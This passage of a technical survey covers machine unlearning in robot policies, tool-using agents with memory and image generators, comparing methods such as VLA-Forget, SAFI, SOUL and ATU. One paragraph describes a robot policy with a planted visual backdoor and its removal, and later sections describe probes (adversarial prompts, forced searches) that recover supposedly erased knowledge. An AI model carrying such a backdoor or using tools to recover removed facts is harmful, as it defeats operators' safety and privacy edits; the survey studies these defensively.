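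This also makes it harder to apply ESD directly. Without an instruction, a VLA model often predicts actions for a default task rather than a neutral action, so negative guidance could push the robot from one task into another.

### How VLA-Forget works

VLA-Forget, published in April 2026, edits all three parts of the model. It uses a forget set, a retain set and a boundary set. The boundary set contains scenes or instructions that resemble the unwanted ones but should lead to the same actions as before the edit.

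The program first decides which layers to edit. For a layer $l$ of the vision encoder or projector, with weights $\theta_l$, let $g_f$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the losses on the forget and retain sets. The score is

$$\phi(l) = \frac{\|g_f\|}{\|\theta_l\| + \varepsilon}\,\big(1 - \cos(g_f, g_r)\big)^{\alpha}$$

where $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. Like SLUG's two scores, this one favours layers that strongly affect the unwanted behaviour but have little effect on the rest. For example, at $\alpha = 1$, a layer with a first factor of 0.02 and a cosine of 0.9 scores 0.002. A layer with a first factor of only 0.01 but a cosine of −0.2 scores 0.012, so the program prefers it. For the language model's upper layers, the score is simply $\|g_f\| / (\|g_r\| + \varepsilon)$.

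Training then minimises

$$L_1 + a\,L_2 - b\,L_3 - c\,L_4$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are adjustable weights and the four losses, in order, are:

- **Retain loss.** This measures errors in the retained actions and how far the model's predictions for them have moved from the original's.
- **Feature loss.** This keeps the outputs of the vision encoder and projector close to the original ones on the retain and boundary sets.
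- **Forget loss.** This is the prediction error on the unwanted actions. Training raises it, as in gradient ascent.
- **Mismatch loss.** This is the KL divergence between the edited and original models' predictions on the forget set. Training raises it too, to discourage a return to the old response.

The last two losses can grow without limit, so the method relies on the other terms and on stopping early. When the gradients for forgetting and retaining conflict, the program removes the conflicting component before the update. No term specifies what the robot should do instead of the unwanted action.

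The edit has three stages, each of which trains low-rank adapters while the rest of the model stays fixed:

1. In the vision encoder, it weakens the visual cues that trigger the behaviour.
2. In the projector, it weakens the link between those cues and the instruction.
3. In the upper layers of the language model, it suppresses the remaining tendency to produce the action. If the behaviour persists, the program adds the layer with the next-highest score and continues.

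### Results on two models

Ranjan and Polyzou tested OpenVLA-7B on parts of Open X-Embodiment, a collection of robot recordings. SalUn, one of the competing methods, changes only the weights that matter most for the forget set, while SSD shrinks weights that are unusually important for that set. An episode counts as a safety violation if it includes a forbidden action, such as moving towards the wrong object.

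| Method | Forgetting score | Retention score | Task success | Safety violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 78 | 83 | 68% | 17% |
| SalUn | 89 | 88 | 71% | 12% |
| Gradient ascent | 93 | 60 | 40% | 5% |
| NPO | 90 | 88 | 74% | 8% |
| VLA-Forget | 93 | 91 | 78% | 5% |

Gradient ascent produced as much forgetting as VLA-Forget but left the robot unable to do most tasks. NPO trailed VLA-Forget by three points in forgetting and four in task success. Scores typically vary by one to three points between runs, so this lead is small, but it recurred in two other tests. On PushT, where a robot pushes a T-shaped block to a target, task success was 69% for VLA-Forget, 65% for NPO and 22% for gradient ascent. On a second model, π0-FAST, task success was 75%, 72% and 38%.

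These scores are hard to interpret in absolute terms. The tables have no row for the unedited model, so they don't show how much the edit reduced task success. The forgetting score is based on prediction error, which has no upper limit, and the paper doesn't explain how it converts this error to a score near 100. A score of 93 therefore doesn't mean that 93% of the behaviour is gone. A separate comparison of the models before and after editing shows that VLA-Forget reduced accuracy in predicting retained actions by 21 percentage points, the smallest loss of the five methods but still a large one. The paper describes task success as closed-loop but doesn't name the simulator or robot used for the Open X-Embodiment tasks.

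Compressing the model can undo part of an edit. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits by rounding it to one of a few values. If the values are 0.1 apart, an original weight of 0.52 and an edited weight of 0.54 both become 0.5, and that part of the edit disappears. With four bits per weight, VLA-Forget's forgetting score on OpenVLA-7B fell from 93 to 88, NPO's from 90 to 82 and gradient ascent's from 93 to 80. Their safety violations rose to 8%, 13% and 16% respectively. SalUn's violations fell from 12% to 10% even though its forgetting score dropped by 11 points, so the two measures don't always worsen together. Ranjan and Polyzou don't report task success after compression.

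### Do all three parts need editing?

Ranjan and Polyzou argue that unwanted behaviour is spread across the model and that editing one part is often insufficient. They tested this by applying VLA-Forget to different parts of OpenVLA-7B:

| Parts edited | Forgetting score | Task success | Safety violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | 85 | 65% | 12% |
| Projector | 82 | 75% | 15% |
| Language model | 90 | 74% | 8% |
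| Vision encoder and language model | 93 | 70% | 6% |
| Projector and language model | 92 | 77% | 6% |
| All three | 93 | 78% | 5% |

Editing the language model alone gives most of the benefit and matches NPO on all three measures. Also editing the projector improves the results modestly. Adding the vision encoder changes each figure by only one point, which is within the variation between runs, so the experiment doesn't show that all three parts need editing. Editing the vision encoder may still help with faults that originate in the image, but the reported averages don't separate faults by cause.

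Other studies have changed robot behaviour without editing the vision encoder. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of a model on one skill, recorded how its weights changed, and subtracted that change from a model with many skills. Subtracting it only from the vision-language part, whose image encoder stayed frozen, suppressed the skill as effectively as subtracting it from the whole model. Subtracting it only from the action head, a separate network that outputs movements, left the skill working in 80% of trials.

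*Behavior Uncloning* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents MoRE, a method that changes how a robot does a task, for example so that it hands over a knife handle-first. A temporary classifier recognises the unwanted way of doing the task, and training moves the policy towards the acceptable one. When applying MoRE to π0.5, a VLA model that generates continuous movements, the researchers froze the vision encoder. In a simulated pushing task, MoRE raised the share of attempts that succeeded in the desired way from 41% to 72%. A model trained only on the desired demonstrations reached 82%.

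Removing a backdoor may not require editing the vision encoder, even when the trigger is visual. In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a policy with a planted backdoor. When a certain box was in view, the robot put it where the attacker chose. Their method, SAFI, reduced the attack's success rate from 87.5% to zero by changing only the language layers and action head.

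### Stopping a task that has already begun

Liu and colleagues also tested whether an edited policy can stop partway through a forbidden task. They started the task with the original policy, then switched to the edited one either soon after the gripper began to close or later. They used OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that predicts eight continuous actions at a time. The table shows average results across three groups of tasks from LIBERO, a standard set of simulated robot tasks. Incidents are mainly dropped or fallen objects.

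| Method | Forbidden task completed from the start | Completed after takeover | Incidents after takeover | Success on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 98.1% | 99.7% | 12.1% | 95.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 1.1% | 12.2% | 16.3% | 0% |
| NPO with retained tasks | 1.5% | 31.9% | 19.9% | 95.9% |
| RMU | 39.9% | 50.6% | 14.4% | 97.5% |
| VLA-Forget | 0.4% | 30.9% | 20.3% | 72.9% |
| SAFI | 0% | 1.3% | 0% | 94.6% |

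VLA-Forget almost eliminated the forbidden tasks when the edited policy controlled the robot from the beginning, but the policy still completed nearly a third of them when it took over partway through. NPO showed the same pattern. The VLA-Forget results are weak evidence about the original method, because Liu and colleagues had to adapt it to continuous actions and the saved model's outputs changed when they reloaded it. The incident rate also needs careful interpretation, because most of the unedited policy's incidents came from successful attempts to put an item in a basket, where letting the item fall counted as a drop.

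After gradient ascent, the policy produced the robotic equivalent of gibberish, often sending commands at or beyond the controller's limits in every episode. In tests where the robot held an object, the object ended up on average 64 cm from its position at takeover, compared with 3 cm after SAFI.

SAFI performs better because it teaches the robot a replacement behaviour. It takes demonstrations of the forbidden task, changes every arm command to "no movement" and keeps the gripper's current setting. Each update combines a batch of these edited examples with a batch of ordinary demonstrations of permitted tasks, weighting the two losses equally. Holding still plays the same role as the anchor concept in UCE. The edited examples have to cover the whole task. When Liu and colleagues used only examples from before the gripper closed, the robot completed 99% to 100% of the forbidden tasks after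 takeover. The same number of examples spread across whole demonstrations reduced this to 0.6%.

SAFI was tested only on tasks where holding still was safe. A robot with an unstable object may need to put it down first.

Removing one skill can also damage others. When Wang and colleagues subtracted skills from OpenVLA-7B, success on the three skills that had worked well enough to test fell to 0%, but the remaining skills succeeded in only about half of trials. On a smaller model, they compared methods for removing one skill. All eliminated it, but average success on nine other skills fell from 93% before editing to 88% after gradient difference, 74% after subtraction and 0% after gradient ascent. Subtraction needs no data at the time of the edit, but gradient difference is the better choice if demonstrations of the other skills are available.

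### Sparse feature policy unlearning

A robot can also misjudge what it has already done. It may close its gripper in empty air, move to the destination and open the gripper there, as if it had carried the object. Lee, Park and colleagues (October 2026), in *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*, call this state hallucination. Their method, SOUL, suppresses internal features that become active during the mistake.

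SOUL uses a sparse autoencoder, as PISCES and CRISP do, to split the activations of image tokens inside the model into 4,096 features. It averages each feature over a region of the picture, such as the gripper or target object, and records the highest value during each attempt. It then averages these values over failures with hallucination ($m_H$), other failures ($m_O$) and successes without hallucination ($m_C$). The main score is

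$$s = m_H - \tfrac{1}{2}(m_C + m_O)$$

A feature with averages of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1 scores 0.7. Including other failures helps exclude features that respond to any failure. The final ranking gives this contrast more weight and penalises features linked to success.

The program selects five combinations of feature and region to suppress, $F$, and five linked to success to strengthen, $R$. With $z$ for a feature's activation in its region, training adjusts low-rank adapters to minimise

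$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{hallucination}}\Big[\tfrac{1}{|F|}\sum_{F} z^2\Big] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{success}}\Big[\tfrac{1}{|R|}\sum_{R} z\Big]$$

Neither term includes the robot's actions, so the method depends on these features having the right effect on behaviour. Lee and colleagues tested it on simulated pick-and-place tasks:

| Model and test | Version | Attempts with hallucination | Task success |
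|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Plus | Unedited | 70.0% | 26.0% |
| | Gradient ascent | 84.0% | 0% |
| | SOUL | 44.0% | 58.0% |
| π0.5, RoboCasa | Unedited | 40.0% | 41.9% |
| | Gradient ascent | 60.0% | 4.8% |
| | SOUL | 22.9% | 54.3% |

SOUL made both models more successful, whereas gradient ascent made even hallucinations more frequent. Taking a feature's location in the picture into account reduced hallucinations. Averaged over the two models, they occurred in 33.5% of attempts with region-based selection and 45.8% without it. In 50 attempts across the two models on a real robot arm, SOUL raised the share of successes without hallucination by an average of 20 percentage points.

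The fault is still common after the edit, and SOUL has been compared with only one other method, a weak one. Lee and colleagues write that they know of no earlier baseline for unlearning in robot policies, although VLA-Forget had appeared six months before. Fine-tuning on successful attempts would also be a useful comparison, because it might reduce the fault without a search for features.

### Real robots and longer tasks

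Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics* that ordinary fine-tuning did well in a real-robot test. They trained π0.5 on 130 demonstrations of moving a cup, 30 of which taught it to release the cup in the wrong place. The policy succeeded in 2 of 20 trials. Fine-tuning on the good demonstrations raised this to 18, an edit similar to MoRE raised it to 17, and gradient ascent raised it to 8. A policy retrained without the bad demonstrations succeeded in 19.

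After all three edits, however, a test based on prediction error could still perfectly distinguish the 30 bad demonstrations from similar ones outside the training data. After retraining, the test did little better than chance. Correct behaviour in a closed loop therefore doesn't show that the demonstrations' influence is gone. A few trials can also miss a fault, since even the unedited policy behaved correctly at two of the 20 starting positions.

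The request may instead be to remove one person's influence from a robot that several people have corrected. Pathak and Krishna (2026) simulated this with small policies in *Who Taught the Robot That?*. When users took full control to correct the robot, replaying the other users' training sessions in their original order removed the person's influence as completely as random variation allowed. When users only nudged the robot, no method removed the influence completely, because the other users' recorded corrections included movements that the removed person had taught it.

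Longer tasks remain a weak point. Ranjan and Polyzou acknowledge that their benchmarks may miss long tasks, accumulating errors and unusual situations on real robots, and that repeated edits could gradually damage a policy. On LIBERO's long tasks, Wang and colleagues found that subtraction suppressed only two of four skills, and that success on the skills it should have preserved averaged 11.7%.

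## Removing knowledge from agents with memory and tools

A language-model agent is a language model that software connects to tools and often to a stored memory. Like a robot policy, the model works in a loop. It reads a request and either answers or calls a tool, such as a web search or a customer database. The software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there. The memory holds entries from earlier conversations, and the software looks up the most relevant ones for each new request.

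Editing an agent's weights removes a fact from only one of the places where the agent can find it. After training has removed someone's address from the weights, the agent may still find it in a saved conversation, in a summary of that conversation or through a search. The fact can also move between these places, which *Agentic Unlearning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls backflow. For example, if a fact has been deleted from memory but remains in the weights, the model can mention it in a conversation, and the software then saves it to memory again.

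Papers use "agent unlearning" for three tasks: removing an agent's ability to use a tool, removing information from both its weights and its memory, and stopping removed information from returning through tools the agent is still allowed to use.

### Removing the skill of using a tool

Some models learn from demonstrations when to call a tool and how to write the call, and this knowledge is stored in their weights. *Tool Unlearning for Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Cheng and Amiri, 2025) gives three reasons to remove it: a security flaw in the tool, a privacy rule, or the tool's retirement. Deleting the tool from the list in the prompt doesn't change the weights, so the model may still write calls to it.

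To remove a tool, ToolDelete trains the tool-using model to respond to requests involving that tool the way a model without tool training would. Further training preserves the model's ability to use its other tools. To protect general abilities, ToolDelete also uses task arithmetic, which adds or subtracts differences between sets of weights.

Cheng and Amiri removed 20% of the tools from ToolAlpaca, a seven-billion-parameter model. In the version that trains the model to prefer the new response to the old one, the score on removed tools fell from 75.7 to 28.7, more than a third of its earlier level. The score on the other tools was 73.1 before the edit, and the paper gives both 73.3 and 75.1 for the score afterward. General ability fell from 24.1 to 23.1. Removing the tools in several rounds worked about as well as removing them all at once.

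ToolDelete weakens a model's ability to use a tool but doesn't withdraw its permission to use it. If an operator blocks a payment tool, the model can still write a payment request, but the request fails. After ToolDelete, the model is worse at writing the request, but the payment service would still process a valid one. Xu and colleagues point out that neither step removes information that earlier tool calls left in files, messages or outside services.

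### What a deletion leaves in memory

Information can be difficult to remove from an agent's memory even when the model's weights never contained it. In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) gave agents invented secret codes. The software saved each message, built a summary from the saved records and then deleted the original message. A matched agent went through the same steps without receiving the code.

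When asked once for the code, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave it exactly in about two thirds of cases, while the matched agent never did. This is unsurprising, because the summary joined the records' text and so still contained the code. In a second experiment, only the code's three parts survived, in separate records, along with a public rule for combining them. Qwen, Mistral and Phi-3 models still reconstructed the code in 62% to 99% of cases.

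The remedy that worked was to record which entries each summary came from, discard every summary that had used the deleted message, and rebuild those summaries from the remaining entries. No code was recovered after that. Saleh and colleagues call this an upper bound because their software has a complete record of sources, which real systems often lack.

They also tested a filter that compares each proposed entry with a protected fingerprint of the deleted text. It can stop the agent from saving the code again, but it doesn't remove existing copies and misses any rewording.

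Rebuilding is less reliable when a language model writes the summaries. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026), Xu and colleagues planted secrets in 50 conversation histories and tried several kinds of deletion. Deleting only the raw records left a leakage score of 0.20 on Gemma 3 12B, where zero means no test prompt recovered a secret. Writing new summaries from the cleaned records reduced the score to 0.11. It reached zero only after a full purge, or after the software replaced the secret with a redaction mark in both records and summaries.

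Even a complete record of sources can miss entries that reveal a fact independently. For instance, separate remarks about medicines and clinic visits might reveal a user's diagnosis. *MemCut* (2026) tested 456 facts in three memory systems. Deleting the entry that disclosed a fact lowered the assistant's question-answering accuracy by 12 to 50 percentage points, but 85% to 99% of the facts could still be recovered from the remaining entries. A broader deletion left 48% to 86% recoverable. Even in a system that stored only raw conversation, without summaries, 59% to 62% of the facts remained recoverable after the broader deletion.

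A memory designed for deletion, such as the one in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026), can track where each entry came from. This helps find copies and summaries of a deleted entry, but someone still has to find entries from other sources that hint at the same information.

### Cleaning memory and weights together

Wang and colleagues built a prototype that removes information from both places. Their method, Synchronized Backflow Unlearning, stores the memory as a graph whose links show which summaries and other items came from which entries. It cleans the memory first, so that the weight edit doesn't train on retrieved text that still contains the target:

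1. The software adds the unwanted entries to a blocklist, which keeps them out of search results immediately.
2. It follows the links to everything derived from those entries. It removes items that have no other source and marks affected notes as outdated.
3. It deletes the entries and the vectors used to search for them. When the blocklist exceeds 100 entries, it rebuilds the search index.
4. It trains the weights to forget the same information.

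In step 2, the software keeps a derived item if some of its sources remain, so the item may still contain the deleted fact unless it is rewritten. The paper's formal definition avoids this by removing everything derived from the target, but that would also delete information worth keeping.

For step 4, let $p_\theta$ be the model's token probabilities and $p_{\text{random}}$ those of a network with random, untrained weights. Training minimises

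$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} + \lambda\,T^2\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{random}}\big)$$

where the first term is the ordinary loss on retained questions and the second applies to the forget set. $\lambda$ sets the strength of forgetting, and $T$ is a temperature that flattens both sets of probabilities. An untrained network spreads its probability over many tokens, so the target is uncertainty rather than a particular wrong answer. A model that matched it fully would write gibberish about the removed subject.

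The prototype used II-Medical-8B, a medical language model, and retrieved five of its 2,000 memory entries for each question. The table shows results for removing 100 questions taken from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions. Membership inference uses the model's loss to predict whether an example was in its training data, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Version | Accuracy on removed questions | Accuracy on test questions | Membership inference |
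|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 89.3% | 91.0% | 0.637 |
| Memory cleaned only | 85.7% | 88.3% | 0.621 |
| Weights edited only | 74.3% | 91.0% | 0.583 |
| Both | 73.0% | 92.5% | 0.552 |

Most of the drop in accuracy came from the weight edit. Cleaning the memory as well mainly made the removed questions harder to identify as training data. In a separate test of the memory, accuracy on removed questions fell from 78% to 14%, while accuracy on retained ones rose from 54% to 56%. After a deletion request in a simulated conversation, the agent retrieved none of the deleted entries.

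A model can work out the answers to many exam questions it has not seen, because they test general medicine, so an accuracy of 73% does not necessarily mean that removal failed. II-Medical-8B scored 78.4% on MedQA without any memory. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about removing private facts such as a patient's address, which nobody can work out from medical knowledge.

The paper's claim of a 24.8% improvement in privacy is also generous, because it compares the method with the competitor that had the lowest privacy score. The improvement over gradient ascent, the competitor with the highest score, was 17%. The competing weight edits also left the memory untouched, so they could not remove information stored there.

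It is unclear how much the weight edit adds when the memory is cleaned thoroughly. On MedMCQA, another set of exam questions, rebuilding the whole memory from retained entries reduced accuracy on removed questions to 72.0% without changing the weights. The combined method reduced it to 71.3%, while just deleting the entries left it at 88.3%.

### Edited models with memory and search

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, tested whether models made to forget by ordinary weight edits would still forget when they worked as agents. They used 200 questions about ten of TOFU's invented authors, whom the models were meant to forget, and 3,800 about the rest. They edited Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B with gradient difference, NPO and KL minimisation, which combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing predictions on retained text. Each edited model then answered alone,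 with a memory, with a tool for searching stored web pages, and with both.

The score, token-level F1, measures the overlap between the words of the answer and those of a reference answer:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{words in common}}{\text{words in answer} + \text{words in reference}}$$

A correct three-word answer to a question with a 30-word reference would score only $6/33$, or 18%. The table gives average scores in percent.

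| Model | Edit | Forget: alone | Memory | Search | Both | Retain: alone | Memory | Search | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 49.8 | – | – | – | 50.2 | – | – | – |
| | Gradient difference | 43.5 | 44.7 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 48.7 | 69.7 | 24.8 | 26.1 |
| | KL minimisation | 47.9 | 45.9 | 16.9 | 19.1 | 50.4 | 71.2 | 24.8 | 28.5 |
| | NPO | 27.0 | 32.1 | 14.5 | 15.8 | 34.4 | 46.9 | 15.2 | 23.3 |
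| Qwen | None | 43.6 | – | – | – | 43.4 | – | – | – |
| | Gradient difference | 20.9 | 22.0 | 4.1 | 14.5 | 32.0 | 52.6 | 5.3 | 45.3 |
| | KL minimisation | 16.8 | 30.1 | 14.9 | 36.9 | 19.1 | 48.8 | 18.7 | 63.0 |
| | NPO | 21.9 | 27.5 | 10.7 | 18.3 | 24.7 | 51.6 | 15.1 | 52.8 |

Memory raised the score on the forget set in five of six cases, which Lin and colleagues interpret as the return of removed knowledge. The evidence for this is weak. On average, memory added 22 points on retained authors but only four on forgotten ones. According to one caption, the memory and search stores contain no record of the authors to forget, although the description of the dataset suggests that they cover all 200. If the caption is right, the extra points can't come from retrieving the deleted facts. They may come from entries about other authors, which show the model how reference answers are usually worded.

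One example does suggest real recovery. After NPO, Qwen correctly said that a forgotten author's mother was a zoologist when it had memory, but not without it. Running the unedited models with the same memory would have helped explain the scores, but the experiment tested them only without memory or search.

Search lowered the average score on forgotten authors from 29.7 to 12.9, but it lowered the average on retained authors by about as much, from 34.9 to 17.3, so this isn't successful forgetting. After gradient difference, Llama called the search tool for 97% of questions about retained authors and still answered them worse than it did without it. Qwen returned nothing for 24% to 58% of questions, depending on the edit and the set.

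Some of the remaining points may not reflect any knowledge. In one answer, Qwen with search described the wrong author and still scored 16.9%, about the same as Llama's average on forgotten authors after unlearning with gradient difference. These models used search too poorly for the experiment to show whether tools can bring back a forgotten fact.

The experiment shows that a model's score when tested alone doesn't predict how the full agent will behave. KL minimisation gave Qwen its lowest score on forgotten authors when the model answered on its own, but the highest of the three edits when it had both memory and search. Qwen hardly ever used the search tool in that condition, so memory probably caused most of the change.

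### Keeping removed facts from returning through tools

*Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence that tools can undo the visible effect of a weight edit. The paper considers a company that releases an edited model, which someone else then connects to search tools. The company can't control those tools, so it would have to train the model itself not to use them to recover the removed facts.

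The tests covered 100 real public figures and the Harry Potter books. The agents could search the web, Wikipedia and local databases that contained the relevant facts. The researchers also ran the agent software with its tools switched off, to separate the effect of the tools from the effect of the software. After NPO, Qwen-3-4B scored 44.6 on facts about the removed people when it answered directly, 45.8 in the agent software without tools and 68.6 with tools. The tools therefore caused almost all of the increase. The unedited model scored 57.7 when it answered directly and 74.6 with tools.

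Agentic Tool Unlearning (ATU) has two stages. The first is an ordinary weight edit such as NPO. The second trains the model as an agent with search tools, and another language model judges each complete attempt, including the searches. On questions about the removed subject, a refusal that reveals nothing earns 1 point. An attempt to look up the answer loses half a point even if it finds nothing, and revealing the answer loses 2 points. On other questions, a correct answer earns 1 point and an unnecessary refusal loses 1, so the model can't score well by refusing everything.

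The model makes four attempts at each question. With $R_i$ for the reward of attempt $i$, training uses the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

and makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If the four rewards are −2, −2, −0.5 and 1, the advantages are about −0.9, −0.9, 0.3 and 1.5. The model moves most strongly towards the refusal, but also slightly towards the failed lookup, which was better than revealing the answer. A penalty keeps it close to the model from the first stage. Training also includes 80 exercises with unrelated tools, such as a calendar, so that the model doesn't stop using tools altogether.

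The table shows how much of the removed information the answers contained. The two tests use different scoring rules, so only scores within a row are comparable.

| Test | Model | Unedited, alone | Unedited, tools | NPO, alone | NPO, tools | ATU, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public figures | Qwen-3-4B | 57.7 | 74.6 | 44.6 | 68.6 | 47.5 |
| | Qwen-2.5-7B | 49.3 | 67.6 | 35.1 | 61.7 | 41.5 |
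| | Qwen-3-8B | 58.2 | 86.7 | 28.3 | 86.0 | 33.8 |
| Harry Potter | Qwen-3-4B | 37.9 | 43.3 | 9.7 | 29.8 | 15.8 |
| | Qwen-2.5-7B | 17.7 | 34.9 | 10.0 | 32.9 | 22.4 |

With tools, the edited Qwen-3-8B revealed almost as much as the unedited one. ATU removed most of this effect for the public figures, although the scores stayed somewhat above those of the NPO model without tools. For the books, Qwen-2.5-7B still showed more than half of the increase from tools after ATU.

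The side effects were moderate. On facts related to the removed people, ATU lowered the agent's score from 60.6 to 55.8 on Qwen-3-4B and from 77.2 to 71.1 on Qwen-2.5-7B, but raised it from 80.7 to 85.7 on Qwen-3-8B. On 40 tasks with unfamiliar tools, accuracy was 80% for the unedited model, 92.5% after NPO and 87.5% after ATU.

After training, the Qwen-3-4B agent still used a tool for 63.6% of questions about removed people, down from 76.6%. Much of the improvement must therefore come from the agent searching less effectively or not repeating what it finds. Refusal is the safest response, but the agent sometimes gave a wrong answer instead, such as naming the wrong author for a short-story collection. The scoring counts such answers as successful forgetting, but they could mislead a user.

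Simpler training in the second stage helped less. On Qwen-3-4B, fine-tuning on fixed refusals left a score of 59.9, and training on pairs of better and worse attempts left 58.1. Both methods took less compute than ATU and did less damage to related facts. ATU also depends heavily on its judge, and its scores with two other models as judges were 53.1 and 60.0. When the prompt required a search before answering, ATU's score rose from 47.5 to 59.6, so a determined user can still recover some of the information.

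### One request, place by place

Suppose a former customer asks a shop to make its support agent forget their old address. The shop trained the agent's model on past emails, and the agent stores conversations and can look up customers in a database. The address may be in the model, the stored conversations and the database, and each possible remedy affects each of them differently.

| Where the address is | Deletion | Editing | Withdrawing permission |
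|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Deleting the training email has no effect unless the shop retrains the model. | A weight edit can stop the model from giving the address but may miss some ways of asking. | No effect, because the model needs no tool to answer. |
| Memory entry | Removes this copy and the rest of the entry. | Redacting the address keeps the rest. | Hides the entry from the agent, but the text remains. |
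| Summary of several entries | Removes the address and everything else in the summary. | Rebuilding the summary from cleaned entries keeps the other information. | Hides the summary, but the text remains. |
| Customer database | Removes the address for everyone who uses the database. | Replacing it with the new address keeps the record useful. | Stops the agent from looking it up, while authorised staff still can. |
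| Outside website | Only the site's owner can delete it. | Only the site's owner can change it. | Stops the agent from visiting that site, but another may have the same address. |

If the shop deletes only the memory entry, a summary or a saved reply can still supply the address. Xu and colleagues call this split forgetting, in which the deletion succeeds in one place but another still reveals the information. Restoring an old backup could also bring the address back.

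The shop should block the entry from retrieval before deleting it and rebuilding the summaries that used it. If the model can still give the address without memory or tools, the shop needs to edit the weights or retrain. It also has to correct the database or restrict the agent's access to it, since otherwise the agent could look up the address and save it to memory again. None of these steps affects emails the agent has already sent.

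### When an access rule is better than a weight edit

An access rule is usually the better remedy when the operator controls the tool that holds the information. The software enforces the rule, so it works even if the model attempts a forbidden call. It takes effect immediately, is easy to reverse and doesn't damage the model's other knowledge. It can also give users different access. A delivery worker may need an address that a marketing assistant shouldn't see, and a weight edit can't make that distinction because both use the same model.

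An operator who wants to stop an agent from making payments can withdraw its payment credentials. ToolDelete would be a poor substitute because the model it edited kept some skill with the removed tools. Removing the skill makes more sense for a model that other people will run with their own tools, or as an extra safeguard in case someone restores access by mistake.

A weight edit is necessary when the model can produce the unwanted material without any tool, as with hazardous knowledge from its original training. A company that releases the weights also can't rely on filters or access rules. Chen and colleagues designed ATU for this situation. They acknowledge that it doesn't fully solve the problem and suggest combining it with access controls on tools where possible.

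Chen and colleagues' test on public figures raises the question of whether a model should withhold facts that anyone can look up. Finding and citing published facts is useful behaviour in an ordinary research assistant. They reply that a citation doesn't satisfy a legal or contractual duty not to disclose the material. If the duty covers only one product or group of users, an access rule can be limited to that product or group, while a weight edit withholds the fact from everyone who uses the model.

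## Testing whether a concept is gone or only suppressed

An edited model that no longer draws churches may have lost the ability to draw them, or it may only have stopped responding to the word. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish these two outcomes. Bayes' rule shows the difference:

$$P(x \mid c) \propto P(x)\,P(c \mid x)$$

Here $P(x)$ is the probability that the model produces image $x$ without a prompt, and $P(c \mid x)$ measures how strongly it associates that image with the concept $c$. Guidance-based avoidance disturbs $P(c \mid x)$. The prompt no longer produces a church, but something else can still lead the model to draw one. Destruction-based removal lowers $P(x)$ for images of churches, so the model rarely draws one by any method.

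### Probing edited image generators

Lu and colleagues tested seven kinds of edit on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using ten objects and three artists' styles. They used five kinds of probe:

- A program searches for an input that brings the concept back. It either looks for adversarial prompts or learns a new word vector from example pictures, a technique called textual inversion.
- The edited model receives visual context. It fills in the masked centre of a picture of the concept, or finishes a picture after the original model has done the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps.
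- The program adds extra noise after each denoising step, so that generation can wander off the path the edit prescribes.
- A small classifier learns to recognise the concept in unfinished images, and its gradient steers generation towards the concept.
- The researchers increase the strength of the edit gradually and look at what the model draws instead.

The table shows how often a classifier recognised the removed concept and, in the last column, concepts that should have stayed. The figures come from *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* RECE is another closed-form edit, STEREO is designed to resist adversarial prompts, and the task vector method subtracts a learned change from the weights.

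| Edit | Plain prompt | Learned word | Adversarial prompt | Finished after 5 steps | Finished after 10 steps | Added noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 21.0% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 16.6% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
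| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 10.3% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

All seven edits pass the plain test. UCE and both versions of ESD fail every other probe, which suggests that the edited model avoids the concept but still has it. Gradient ascent, STEREO and the task vector method resist most probes, but they also do the most damage to unrelated concepts. Some of their resistance may come from the model drawing everything less well.

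Recovering a concept with a probe doesn't always prove that the concept survived in the model, because the probe may supply some of it. People also use textual inversion to teach a generator new objects, so some of the recovered content may come from the example pictures. In the probe that begins with ten steps by the original model, the unfinished picture may already contain the outline of a church. Running the same probes on a model that had never seen the concept would show how much the probes themselves contribute.

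The masked pictures were hard to score because the classifier was also given the unmasked surroundings. It recognised the concept in 62% to 69% of the pictures after every edit, compared with 78% for the unedited model. The task vector model still filled the gap with recognisable parts of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*, even though it resisted learned words.

For the noise probe, the researchers ran several attempts and kept the best match, so the result shows what a model can draw rather than how often it does. The edited models almost never drew the concept with the usual deterministic sampler, but with a standard sampler that adds moderate noise, the classifier recognised it in 13% of pictures after ESD-u, 17% after UCE and 20% after ESD-x.

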